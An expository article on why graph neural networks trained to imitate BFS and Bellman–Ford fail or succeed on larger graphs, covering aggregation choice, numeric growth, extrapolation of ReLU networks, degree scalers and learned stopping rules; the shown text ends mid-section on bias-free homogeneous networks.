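# Size extrapolation in neural networks that learn graph algorithms

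## Graph algorithms, graph neural networks and what it means for a graph to be larger

Size extrapolation means good performance by a neural network on inputs larger than any in its training data. Much of the research on it uses graph algorithms. A graph is a set of points (nodes) and links between pairs of them (edges), such as a road map with junctions for nodes and roads for edges. A program that finds shortest routes works on a map with ten junctions or ten million, and a mathematician can prove this in advance. A neural network that has learned to imitate the program from small maps has no such proof. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) points out that experiments can show a network working on certain instances, some of them larger than its training data, but that nothing guarantees the network will work at every size, or even on every input of one size.

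The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* acknowledges that on clean inputs, running an algorithm will always work at least as well as using a network that learned it. The argument for learning the algorithm depends on messy inputs. A shortest-path program needs one number per road, but real traffic data is noisy and incomplete, and someone must first reduce it to those numbers. Veličković and Blundell propose training a network on the abstract algorithm, freezing its core, and then fitting new input and output layers that work on raw data. This works only if the core still behaves like the algorithm on graphs unlike the ones it trained on, and larger graphs are the most obvious case.

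### Two algorithms by hand

An example graph has five nodes, s, a, b, c and d, and five edges whose weights can be read as road lengths: s–a has weight 4, s–b 1, a–b 2, a–c 1 and c–d 3. The search starts from s, the source.

Breadth-first search (BFS) finds the nodes reachable from the source, in order of their distance in edges. The textbook chapter *Shortest Paths* describes the search as a wavefront expanding outward. The textbook program takes nodes one at a time from a queue, but the version that neural networks imitate advances the whole wavefront at once. Every node holds a bit that is 1 if the node has been reached and 0 otherwise, and at each step a node's bit becomes 1 if any neighbour's bit is already 1.

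Bellman–Ford takes the edge weights into account. Every node starts with a tentative distance, which is 0 at the source and infinity elsewhere. At each step, the algorithm updates all nodes at once. For each node, it adds each neighbour's tentative distance to the weight of the edge between that neighbour and the node, and keeps the smallest sum if it is smaller than the node's current distance.

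| Step | BFS: nodes reached | s | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | s, a, b | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | s, a, b, c | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | ∞ |
| 3 | all | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | all | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The five columns on the right hold the Bellman–Ford distances. At step 2 the value at a falls from 4 to 3, because the route through b has total weight 1 + 2. In the same step c gets 4 + 1 = 5, from the old value at a. The lower value at a reduces the values at c in step 3 and d in step 4, and a fifth step changes nothing. BFS finishes after three steps because d is three edges from s, while Bellman–Ford needs four because the lowest-weight route, s–b–a–c–d, has four edges. After t steps, the Bellman–Ford value at a node is the total weight of the best route from s that uses at most t edges. With positive weights, no lowest-weight route visits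 a node twice, so Bellman–Ford never needs more than n − 1 steps on a graph of n nodes.

### Message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a vector, the hidden state, and updates it from the vectors of the node's neighbours. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, trained such networks to carry out BFS and Bellman–Ford. In slightly simplified notation the general update stands first here, with Bellman–Ford below it:

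$$h_i^{(t+1)} = U\Big(h_i^{(t)},\ \bigoplus_{j \in N(i)} M\big(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

$$d_i^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(d_i^{(t)},\ \min_{j \in N(i)} \big(d_j^{(t)} + w_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

Here N(i) is the set of neighbours of node i. The hidden state h corresponds to the tentative distance d, and the edge features e correspond to the weight w. The message function M, a small neural network, has to learn to add a distance and a weight. The aggregation ⊕ combines the messages of all neighbours into one vector and corresponds to the inner minimum. The update function U, also learned, has to reproduce the outer minimum. For BFS, the message is the neighbour's bit, and both minima become maxima.

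Researchers call this kind of match algorithmic alignment. The architecture already supplies the loop over neighbours, so training has to find only two simple functions. The Gradient's essay reports that a closer match lets a network learn from fewer examples. In *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2020) write one step of Bellman–Ford exactly as a GNN layer, and note that the layer can use a maximum instead of a minimum if the network flips the signs.

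The designer chooses the aggregation. Five aggregations are common, and node a at step 3 of the example shows how they differ. Its three candidate distances are 4 (through s), 3 (through b) and 6 (through c).

- The sum is 13.
- The mean is about 4.3.
- The maximum is 6.
- The minimum is 3, which is what Bellman–Ford wants.
- A softmax-weighted average gives each message a positive weight proportional to e raised to some score, with the weights adding up to 1. Attention networks learn the scores. If the score is minus the candidate distance, the result is about 3.4, close to the minimum without equalling it.

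All five ignore the order of the neighbours and accept any number of them, so the same learned functions fit any graph. Their accuracy can still differ greatly. In the 2019 experiments, the networks trained on 20-node graphs and had to predict which neighbour comes just before each node on its shortest path. At 20 nodes, the final answers were right 96.8% of the time with the maximum, 93.2% with the mean and 80.5% with the sum. At 100 nodes, the figures were 88.8%, 43.9% and 37.3%. Testing only at the training size would have hidden most of the gap between the maximum and the mean.

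### Encoder, processor, decoder and hints

Most networks in this field add an encoder and a decoder to the message-passing update, which is called the processor. At each step, the encoder turns the algorithm's current values, such as the source marker and the tentative distances, into vectors. The processor then computes new hidden states, and the decoder uses them to output the step's results, such as whether a node has been reached, its new distance and its best neighbour. These results can serve as inputs for the next step. Veličković, Ying and colleagues used single linear layers for the encoder and decoder, so that the processor holds nearly everything the network learns. They also added a small termination network that predicts after each step whether to stop.

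The processor uses the same learned parameters at every step. In an ordinary deep network, each layer has its own parameters, so ten layers give exactly ten rounds of message passing. A shared processor can run for any number of rounds (the depth), such as four on the five-node graph and four thousand on a larger one.

Training on final answers alone lets the network learn some other procedure that happens to work on small graphs. Hints limit which procedures fit the training data. A hint is the algorithm's correct intermediate result at a given step, so the rows of the table above are the hints for the five-node graph. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) recorded hints for 30 textbook algorithms and tried to choose them so that one round of message passing is enough to get from one hint to the next. The loss compares the decoded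 result with the hint at every step. During training, their baseline networks receive the true hint as their next input half of the time and their own prediction otherwise. At test time they receive only their own predictions, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

Hints also allow a better check of a network than its final answer alone. A network that marks every node as reached at step 1 gives the right final answer for BFS on any connected graph without having performed the search.

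### Why k steps reach k edges

Before any message passing, a node's state depends only on its own input. Each round can bring in information from one edge further away, so after k rounds the state can depend only on inputs from nodes within k edges. Tang and colleagues state this for GNNs with k layers, and it also holds for k applications of a shared processor.

In the five-node graph, the state of d after three rounds depends on the state of c after two, which depends on the state of a after one. That state of a combines only the inputs at a's own edges, so the weight of the edge s–b does not affect the state of d at that point. Raising that weight from 1 to 100 changes the right answer for d from 7 to 8, because the shortest path now uses the direct edge from s to a. The state of d after three rounds is the same in both graphs, so no training can make a three-round network correct on both.

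So depth has to grow with the distance that information must travel. The usual measure of this is the diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes, where distance is the fewest edges connecting them. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a GNN may need time proportional to the diameter for operations that are instantaneous in a program with central memory. Weighted problems can take more steps than the diameter, as Bellman–Ford's fourth step on a graph of diameter 3 shows.

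One way around the limit is to let messages pass between all pairs of nodes and flag the pairs that have a real edge. The CLRS baselines do this by default. Information then crosses the graph in one round, but every node aggregates messages from the entire graph, and the computation per round grows with the square of the node count.

### What grows when a graph grows

A "larger" graph usually means one with more nodes. Tang and colleagues measure a graph's scale by three quantities: its node count, its diameter and the magnitude of the numbers on its nodes and edges. Degree, the number of neighbours a node has, should be included too, since it determines how many messages each aggregation combines. These four quantities can vary almost independently.

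On a path, a single line of nodes, each new node adds one to the diameter, while no degree ever exceeds 2. Erdős–Rényi graphs, the random graphs that join each pair of nodes with the same probability p, behave in nearly the opposite way. A short proof in the course notes *Erdős–Rényi random graphs* shows that for fixed p the diameter is almost certainly 2 once the graph is big enough. The expected number of node pairs without a common neighbour is

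$$\binom{n}{2}(1-p^2)^{n-2},$$

and any two nodes that do share a neighbour are at most two edges apart. With p = 1/2 the formula gives about 2.1 such pairs at 16 nodes and 0.00004 at 64. Going from 16 nodes to 64 therefore makes these graphs, if anything, shallower, while the average degree climbs from 7.5 to 31.5. A test set of this kind puts a lot of strain on the aggregation and hardly any on depth.

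Distances grow slowly with the number of nodes n even when the graph stays sparse. If the average degree stays at some constant λ above 1, each step outward from a node multiplies the number of newly reached nodes by about λ, so the typical distance between two nodes is log n / log λ. For λ = 6, this is 3.9 edges at a thousand nodes and 7.7 at a million. *The diameter of sparse random graphs* (Riordan and Wormald, 2008) proves that the diameter is larger than the typical distance, because a few nodes lie at the ends of long thin branches, but still grows only in proportion to log n.

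Benchmark designers have begun to control these quantities separately. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) includes a size test on random graphs with an average degree of 6.4. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023), a sparse extension of the CLRS benchmark, lowers p as n grows, so that the average degree rises only with the logarithm of n. It also adds Delaunay graphs, which link points in the plane into triangles and have an average degree below 6. In its tests, BFS networks still perform well on large random graphs but do much worse on Delaunay graphs with the same number of nodes, so node count alone cannot explain why a graph is hard.

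Depth is the likely cause. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, measured the distance from the source to the farthest node. In random graphs drawn with the SALSA-CLRS settings, the average is 2.6 edges at 16 nodes and only 4.1 at 800, while in 800-node Delaunay graphs it is 17. They also built graphs in which size, density and depth vary more independently. Their mazes have degree 2 and put the farthest node up to 403 edges away. Their chains of 16-node groups, with an edge between every two nodes in a group, are both dense and deep. In a chain of 64 groups (1,024 nodes), the average distance to the farthest node is 77 edges.

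Magnitude can change without the graph's shape changing. Multiplying every weight in the five-node example by ten raises the distance to d to 70, but the algorithm still takes four steps. More often, magnitude increases with depth. With weights between 0 and 1, shortest distances on a graph of diameter k lie between 0 and k. Tang and colleagues observe that a test graph of much larger diameter K requires the network to represent distances up to K. The starting values may change too. A network cannot take infinity as an input, so Veličković, Ying and colleagues replaced it with the longest shortest distance in the graph plus one, which would be 8 in the example and far more on a large map.

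### Running at any size and being right at any size

A shared processor with an aggregation that accepts any number of neighbours will run on any graph, but whether its output is correct depends on M and U, which have been trained only on the values that small graphs produce. Suppose no distance in the training graphs exceeds 10, and the learned message function returns the smaller of d + w and 10. It then agrees with Bellman–Ford on every training graph and every hint, but on a larger graph it assigns the distance 10 to every node more than 10 away.

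Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, trained networks to decide whether one node can reach another in random graphs of 8 nodes. A GNN with four layers scored 99.97% at that size and 95.48% at 24 nodes. A plain network that received the graph as a flat list of numbers fell from 97.79% to 73.05%. Message passing clearly helped, but the GNN still did worse than BFS, which is exact at both sizes. Some of the GNN's drop may be due to its limited depth, since four layers cannot carry information between nodes more than four edges apart.

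In the 2019 experiments, the network could apply its processor as many times as the graph had nodes, so a fixed number of layers cannot explain why its accuracy fell on larger graphs. Even with max aggregation, the best of those tested, the share of correct final answers to the shortest-path question fell from 96.8% at 20 nodes to 67.7% at 1,500.

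## Why numbers inside the network grow with the graph, and why that causes errors

Some of the unfamiliar values that a larger graph produces come from the task itself, since routes on a bigger map are longer. The rest come from the network's arithmetic. The network adds and multiplies at every step, and a larger graph can mean more steps, more neighbours per step, or both.

### Growth by addition

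If the edges on a route have an average weight of 0.5, a route of 10 edges has length 5 and a route of 1,000 edges has length 500. No design can avoid this growth, because the distances are what the network has to output. The message function then has to add the next edge weight to a distance that may be a hundred times larger than any in training.

Other additive growth is a side effect of the architecture. Many networks use a residual update, which adds a message to the old state and leaves the old state in place:

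$$h^{(t+1)} = h^{(t)} + m^{(t)}$$

If every message has length 1 and they all point in the same direction, the state's length grows by 1 at each step. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical length after t steps is only √t. In both cases, old contributions remain in the state. Researchers have measured growing states in looped models, which apply one block of layers repeatedly.

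### Growth by multiplication

Sum aggregation can multiply the numbers inside a network at every step. Suppose every node has d neighbours and starts with the number 1, and each step replaces a node's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. After one step every node holds d, after two steps d², and after five steps d⁵, which is 1,024 when d is 4 and about a million when d is 16. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (Corso, Cavalleri et al., 2020) gives this as one reason why sums generalise badly to larger graphs, because growth that is linear in the degree at each layer becomes exponential over many layers. The gradients used in training grow in the same way.

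A network can learn to cancel the factor, but only for the degrees in its training graphs. Suppose it trains on 16-node Erdős–Rényi graphs with p = 1/2 and learns to divide each message by the graphs' average degree, 7.5. On 64-node graphs with the same p, the average degree is 31.5, so the network's numbers grow by a factor of about 4.2 per step, or about 1,300 over five steps.

*GraphUniverse* (2025), a generator of synthetic test graphs, includes an experiment in which growing sums inside the network may have caused errors. Networks learned to count triangles on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and were then tested on graphs of up to 700. GIN, which uses sum aggregation, solved the task at the training sizes but failed on the larger graphs. Two architectures with more global components kept their performance. However, the number of triangles usually grows with the graph too, so the experiment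 doesn't show whether the sums inside the network caused GIN's failure.

Repeated multiplication can make the state grow even when each node has few neighbors. The message and update functions contain learned matrices, which together may multiply the length of the state vector by some factor, the gain, at each step. With a gain of 1.05, the state is 1.6 times as long after 10 steps. A decoder trained on 10-step runs can easily compensate for that growth, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove it. After 1,000 steps, the state is about 10²¹ times as long.

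| Quantity | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, edges averaging 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Residual state, unit messages in one direction | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Residual state, unit messages in random directions | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| State with gain 1.05 | 1.6 | 131.5 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| State with gain 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

A gain just below 1 is equally harmful, because the state shrinks toward zero. For the state to stay within a factor of two of its original length over 1,000 steps, the gain must be within about 0.07% of 1. Rounding causes further errors, because a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits. Adding a message of size 1 to an entry of size 10²¹ therefore leaves the entry unchanged.

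### Aggregations and states that stay bounded

The mean, minimum, maximum and softmax-weighted average all return a value between the smallest and the largest message, however many messages arrive. If every message is 1, the result is 1 at degree 4 and at degree 16, and it stays 1 after a thousand repetitions. This bounds only the aggregation, so values can still grow elsewhere. With maximum aggregation, a message function with a gain of 1.05 turns 1 into more than 10²¹ after a thousand steps, and the distances in Bellman–Ford grow even though the algorithm takes minima.

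Values can also change a lot while staying within their bounds. In BFS, suppose exactly one neighbour of a node has its bit set to 1. The mean of the neighbours' bits is 0.25 at degree 4 and about 0.06 at degree 16, so a threshold learned on small graphs can miss the signal, while the maximum is 1 in both cases. This dilution may partly explain why mean aggregation lost so much accuracy between 20 and 100 nodes in the 2019 experiments. Softmax weights also shrink as the number of messages grows. A message whose score is 5 higher than all the others gets 91% of the weight among 16 messages, 70% among 64 and 13% among 1,024.

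Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a state vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. In its plain form, the result for a vector with k entries always has length √k, so the vector cannot grow from step to step. But a network that stored distances as lengths would lose them. It can instead store them in the proportions between entries, although larger distances are then harder to tell apart. Take a state with entries (d, 1, −d, −1), where d is the distance. After normalisation, the second entry is 0.277 for d = 5 and 0.232 for d = 6, which a later layer can tell apart. For d = 500 and d = 501, it is 0.002828 and 0.002823.

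The gated recurrent unit (GRU), an update rule first developed for sequences, bounds each entry separately. With h for the old state and a for the aggregated message, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_z a + U_z h + b_z), \qquad r = \sigma(W_r a + U_r h + b_r)$$

$$\tilde h = \tanh\big(W a + U (r \odot h) + b\big), \qquad h' = z \odot h + (1 - z) \odot \tilde h$$

Here σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate r controls how much of the old state enters the candidate state h̃, and the gate z controls how much of the old state carries over to the new state h′. Each entry of h′ is a weighted average of the old entry and the candidate entry. If the old entry lies between −1 and 1, so does the new one, because the candidate always does. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini,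 2020) proves this for any input. It also proves that, for inputs between −1 and 1, a state that starts outside the range shrinks at every step and enters the range after finitely many steps.

The GRU also compresses large inputs by passing them through tanh. A high-degree node can produce a large sum, but tanh(30) and tanh(300) agree to more than 20 decimal places, so the state is nearly the same for either input. The bounded state also limits the output. A linear decoder returns a weighted sum of the state's entries, so a decoder with 128 weights no larger than 0.5 in magnitude and no constant term cannot return a distance above 64.

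### Bounded states can still be unfamiliar

Even when a state is bounded, training may cover only a small part of the range it can take. Suppose one entry of a GRU starts at 0, its candidate value is always close to 1, and the gate z stays at 0.99. After t steps the entry is about 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which is 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.63 after 100 and nearly 1 after 1,000. A network trained on 10-step runs has therefore had no training on values of this entry between 0.1 and 1.

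*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes this as a general explanation of why recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, fail on sequences longer than those in training. According to its "unexplored states hypothesis", the network overfits to the states that short sequences reach, and fails when long sequences lead to other states. After just 100 extra training steps with more varied starting states, Mamba-2 models, a family of recurrent language models, worked on sequences of 32,000 tokens. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, since so little extra training is unlikely to have taught the models much else. The models were not GNNs, but a shared processor also carries a state from step to step.

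In *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026), larger graph size alone did little harm to accuracy when node values stayed within the range covered in training. The neural networks learned from 64-node graphs how node values change over time, and were tested on graphs of up to 8,192 nodes. In three of the simulated systems, a node's value grows with its degree. Networks trained on these systems failed on larger graphs with very uneven degrees, because the best-connected nodes took values outside the range of the training data. The failure was milder when degrees were more even. In two other systems, including a standard model of epidemics, values do not grow with degree, and the networks generalised to larger graphs.

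### How a network continues beyond its training data

Training constrains a network's function only where there are data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with ReLU units still behave quite regularly outside the training data. An MLP alternates learned linear maps with a simple non-linear function, in this case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. GNNs usually use these MLPs for their message and update functions.

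Inputs in a direction v from the origin can be written as tv, and they get far from the data as t increases. A unit in the first hidden layer computes max(0, t(w·v) + b), where w and b are its learned weights and constant. As t increases, this expression can switch between zero and a sloping line at most once. A two-layer network adds up such units, so its output is a straight line after the last switch. Without the constants b, there would be no switches and the output would be proportional to t from the start. Tang and colleagues use this property in their homogeneous networks.

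The finite number of switches means that the output is linear eventually, but eventually might be very far away. Xu and colleagues proved how quickly it happens. For every direction v there is a slope β_v such that

$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for } t \text{ of order } 1/\varepsilon,$$

for any h > 0. The deviation from a straight line therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes a two-layer ReLU network and squared loss, in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime: the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. In this regime the trained network is equivalent to a simpler statistical method, kernel regression, which mathematicians can analyse exactly. The rate comes from an angle. The constants b act like one extra input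 fixed at 1, and the farther out the other inputs are, the less that input can tilt the combined vector. The share of hidden units that have yet to switch falls as the angle does, like 1/t.

Real networks have finite width, so Xu and colleagues also tested networks with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units. They trained them on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, using over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded the outputs along each one from the edge of the training data outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. The fit had an R² above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. Most networks became linear almost as soon as they left the training data.

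The size of the error depends on the function being learned. Suppose a network learns x² perfectly for x between −1 and 1, then continues in a straight line with the slope it has at the edge. It outputs 9 instead of 25 at x = 5, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. If the function is linear, a straight line can be correct everywhere. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network in the same regime learns a linear function correctly if it has enough data and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in training, or allowed only positive values for some inputs, the errors outside the training data were much larger.

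In Bellman–Ford, the message function has to compute d + w, which is linear, but distances and weights are never negative, so the training inputs cannot cover every direction. This gap is less serious than in those experiments because the test inputs are never negative either. But larger graphs change the direction of the input as well as its size. With a weight of 0.5, the ratio of distance to weight is 10 to 1 at a distance of 5 and 1,000 to 1 at a distance of 500. Small graphs produce a ratio of 1,000 to 1 only when a weight is tiny.

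Networks do not always extrapolate in a straight line. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often moved towards a constant as the inputs moved away from the training data, often one close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, suggest that the number of inputs to the network explains part of the difference, because with very many inputs, the kernel that describes a ReLU network stays nearly constant until their values become quite large.

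The paper's main result is a proof that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded, no matter how far the input is from the training data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. The guarantee depends on the training process, since other weights can fit the training data equally well and still give unbounded outputs. In small experiments with sine, linear and quadratic functions, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of normalised networks soon levelled off.

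Levelling off can be an advantage. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins, using proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation and the ordinary network 31%, compared with about 60% and 58% on small proteins. The ordinary network made more extreme predictions. But Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded output need not be correct, and that some tasks require the trend to continue. Computing shortest distances is one such task, as the earlier example of a message function capped at 10 shows.

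### A minimum in the architecture or in the learned functions

Linear extrapolation helps a GNN only if its learned parts need to learn linear functions. Bellman–Ford adds edge weights to distances, which is a linear operation, and then takes the minimum, which is nonlinear. If the GNN uses min aggregation, its message function only has to learn the addition.

With sum aggregation, the learned functions have to produce the minimum themselves. One way to do it uses the approximation

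$$\min_j m_j \approx -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_j e^{-\beta m_j},$$

which improves as β grows. For the candidate distances 4, 3 and 6 from the five-node example, β = 5 gives 2.999. A network could follow this recipe by learning the exponential in its message function and the logarithm in its update function. Within the training range an MLP can approximate both very well. Outside it, the approximations turn into straight lines. Suppose training covered distances up to 10 and the learned exponential leaves that range with a slope of 0.001 where the true slope is almost 0. At distance 500 the error is 0.49. The correct contribution there is practically zero, so one distant neighbour can swamp the contributions of all the near ones.

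Xu and colleagues call the favourable arrangement linear algorithmic alignment. Ordinary algorithmic alignment, in which the functions left to learn may be non-linear, is enough for good results on graphs like those in training. They argue that extrapolation requires the learned functions to be nearly linear, so the non-linear steps must come from the architecture or from how the inputs are prepared. They tested the second option on bodies moving under gravity. A GNN that received masses and positions failed on unseen masses and distances. Another did better when it also received the precalculated gravitational term for each pair of bodies, although this added no new information. The drawback is that someone has to know which non-linear steps the task requires.

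Part of the argument has been proved for one simple task, finding the largest degree in a graph. The network performs a single round of message passing with sum aggregation, and a readout then combines all the node states into one number. If every node starts with the same features, every message is the same constant c, and a node with k neighbours gets the state ck. A maximum readout then returns c times the largest degree, which one linear step can rescale to the largest degree itself. A sum readout returns c times the sum of all degrees, which is twice the number of edges. A five-node star and a five-node path both have four edges, so a network with a sum readout gives the same answer for both, whatever its weights are, even though their largest degrees are 4 and 2.

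The proof for the maximum readout again requires varied training data. The largest and smallest degrees, and the numbers of nodes that have them, must vary enough across the training graphs. Training sets of only paths, cycles or ladders fail this condition because, within each family, all but the very smallest graphs have the same largest degree and the same smallest degree.

In the experiments on this task, networks trained on graphs with 20 to 30 nodes were tested on random graphs with 50 to 100 nodes and edge probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Networks with a maximum readout extrapolated better than those with a sum readout, but the choice of readout mattered much less on graphs like those in training. Networks trained on trees, complete graphs or random graphs extrapolated well, and those trained on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has degree 4 had higher errors, as the proof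 predicts.

For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues trained on 10,000 graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge weights from 1 to 5. They tested on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes, with weights up to 5 in one version and up to 10 in another. Networks built on minima had lower errors than those built on sums. Training on very sparse or very dense graphs raised the errors, and they suspect this is because a network can fit such graphs with a degenerate solution.

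These tests support the case for the minimum, but they cover only part of size extrapolation. The networks ran for exactly three rounds, and every shortest path in the data had at most three edges. The longest possible distance was 15 in training and 30 in the harder test. The tests varied the number of neighbours and the size of the weights but kept the depth fixed, so small errors could not build up over hundreds of steps.

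### Scaling by the logarithm of the degree

Replacing the sum with a minimum or a mean removes the multiplication by degree, but it also removes information about how many neighbours a node has. If all the messages are equal, a node with two neighbours and a node with twenty receive the same mean, minimum and maximum. Some tasks, including the largest-degree task, depend on that difference.

Corso and colleagues looked for a compromise. They start from the fact that a sum is a mean multiplied by the degree d, and replace the factor d with a slower one:

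$$S(d) = \frac{\log(d+1)}{\delta},$$

where δ is the average of log(d + 1) over the training data. A node of typical degree gets a factor near 1. If all training nodes have degree 4, a node of degree 16 gets log 17 / log 5, or about 1.76. Over five steps this multiplies to about 17. A sum with weights adjusted to degree 4 would multiply by 4 at each step and reach 1,024. The growth is still exponential in the number of steps, but with a much smaller base.

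Their architecture, Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation (PNA), computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of the messages. It keeps three versions of each: unchanged, multiplied by S(d) and divided by S(d). A learned layer then combines the twelve results. PNA can also include higher statistical moments. The plain third moment becomes 1,000 times larger when the messages become 10 times larger, so Corso and colleagues take its cube root, which grows at the same rate as the mean.

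Corso and colleagues tested PNA on six tasks at once, including shortest-path lengths, the diameter, and whether the graph is connected. In the main comparison, on graphs of 15 to 50 nodes, the mean squared error was about 0.0007 with the scalers and 0.0017 without them. To test extrapolation, they trained on graphs of 15 to 25 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 50. The number of rounds was half the number of nodes, so it rose from at most 12 in training to 25. Every network got worse as the graphs grew, and some had what the paper calls "feature explosions". PNA remained the best at every size. Among networks with a single aggregation, those using the maximum tended to do best, as in the 2019 experiments.

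The explosions are a little surprising, because the networks in this benchmark passed their states through a GRU after every update, and a GRU bounds the state it returns. It does not bound the sums that feed into it or the outputs of the layers that read the final states, so the growth presumably happened there.

Layer normalisation can also remove the effect of degree scalers, because it cancels any factor that only changes a vector's length. PNA applies its scalers earlier, while the node is combining its messages, so the degree can affect the proportions between the vector's entries. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) describes PostDeg, which instead multiplies the state by a function of the degree after normalisation. PostDeg added little to networks that already used PNA's scalers, which suggests that the two methods supply much the same information.

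None of this helps when information cannot travel far enough. Of the ten graph types in the main benchmark, PNA had its highest error on lines, and Corso and colleagues suspect that it ran for too few rounds to cover the whole graph. Their explanation is consistent with the setup, since the two ends of a 50-node line are 49 edges apart and the network stopped after 25 rounds.

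## Shortest paths: trained below 34 nodes, tested at 5,000

A network can fail on a long line of nodes because it ran for too few steps, because its internal values left the range seen in training, or both. Tang and colleagues addressed the two problems separately in 2020. They used a learned stopping rule to let the network take as many steps as a graph needs, and they removed the bias terms (the constants b in the previous section) so that the network keeps its relative accuracy when all its inputs grow by the same factor. With both changes, a network trained on graphs of 4 to 33 nodes found shortest paths on graphs of 5,000 nodes.

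Training directly on large graphs was impractical. In early experiments, 11 GB of graphics memory was not enough to train a 30-layer GNN on graphs of more than 100 nodes with a batch size of 32.

### The task and the layer

The network receives a graph with one node marked as the source and another as the target, and must output the length of the shortest path between them. Tang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 graphs, with the correct length as the only signal. The network gets no hints and no information about how many steps to take.

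Most of the large tests use lobster graphs. A lobster is a line of nodes with side branches at most two edges long, so its diameter grows almost in proportion to its node count.

The message-passing layer, PathGNN, follows Bellman–Ford closely. An MLP computes a message from each neighbour, and a softmax-weighted average combines the messages. The new state is the entry-by-entry maximum of the old state and that average. One variant uses a plain maximum instead of the average, and another computes the content of each message without input from the receiving node. Tang and colleagues chose among the three by their performance on validation graphs. After the last step, the network takes the maximum over all node states and converts it into a length.

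Because this readout covers every node, signals from the source and the target only have to meet at the middle of the path. A path of d edges therefore needs at least d/2 steps, so 30 layers can handle paths of at most 60 edges.

### A learned stopping rule

After each step k, a small network summarises all the node states and outputs a confidence score c_k between 0 and 1. The score is the probability of stopping at step k if the run has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly step k is then

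$$p_k = c_k \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} (1 - c_i).$$

A program could draw a random number at each step and stop accordingly, but gradients cannot pass through a random draw. The network instead returns the expected state,

$$h = \sum_k p_k\, h^{(k)},$$

and keeps running until the probability of not having stopped yet, the product of all the factors 1 − c_i, falls below a small threshold ε. The output now changes smoothly with the confidence scores, so the error in the predicted length also trains the stopping rule.

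Suppose the confidence is 0 for the first four steps, 0.8 at step 5 and 0.9 at step 6, and the threshold is 0.05. The probability of stopping at step 5 is 0.8, and at step 6 it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of continuing is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the run ends. If an entry of the state is 3 at step 5 and 4 at step 6, its output value is 0.8 × 3 + 0.18 × 4 = 3.12.

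One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that learned stopping already existed. An earlier method, Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), stops when the confidence scores add up to 1. With a constant confidence of 0.05, ACT stops after about 20 steps, while the product rule with a threshold of 0.01 takes 90. ACT also learned much shorter runs in the experiments.

The product rule has a similar weakness at larger scales, because the confidence comes from a sigmoid, the function σ in the GRU equations, which never outputs exactly 0. During training, a confidence of 0.05 at each step is low enough to keep the run going, since no run needs more than 30 steps and the probability of continuing is still 0.21 after 30. After 300 steps it is about 0.0000002, so the run must end earlier, however far the target is. Tang and colleagues added a decay factor of 0.9999 per step, which raised the success rate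 on lobsters with 500 nodes from 67.5% to 100% and allowed their networks to run for 2,500 steps.

It is unclear why such a mild factor helps so much. Over 300 steps it compounds to only 0.97, and the published pseudocode applies it to the probability of continuing, which alone would end a run slightly sooner.

### Networks without bias terms

A function f is homogeneous if f(λx) = λf(x) for every positive λ. Shortest-path length has this property, since multiplying every edge weight by ten multiplies the length by ten. To give a network the same property, Tang and colleagues removed all bias terms and allowed only activation functions that are themselves homogeneous, such as ReLU. Each layer then computes ReLU(Wx) for some learned matrix W, and for positive λ

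$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W\lambda x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda W x) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx).$$

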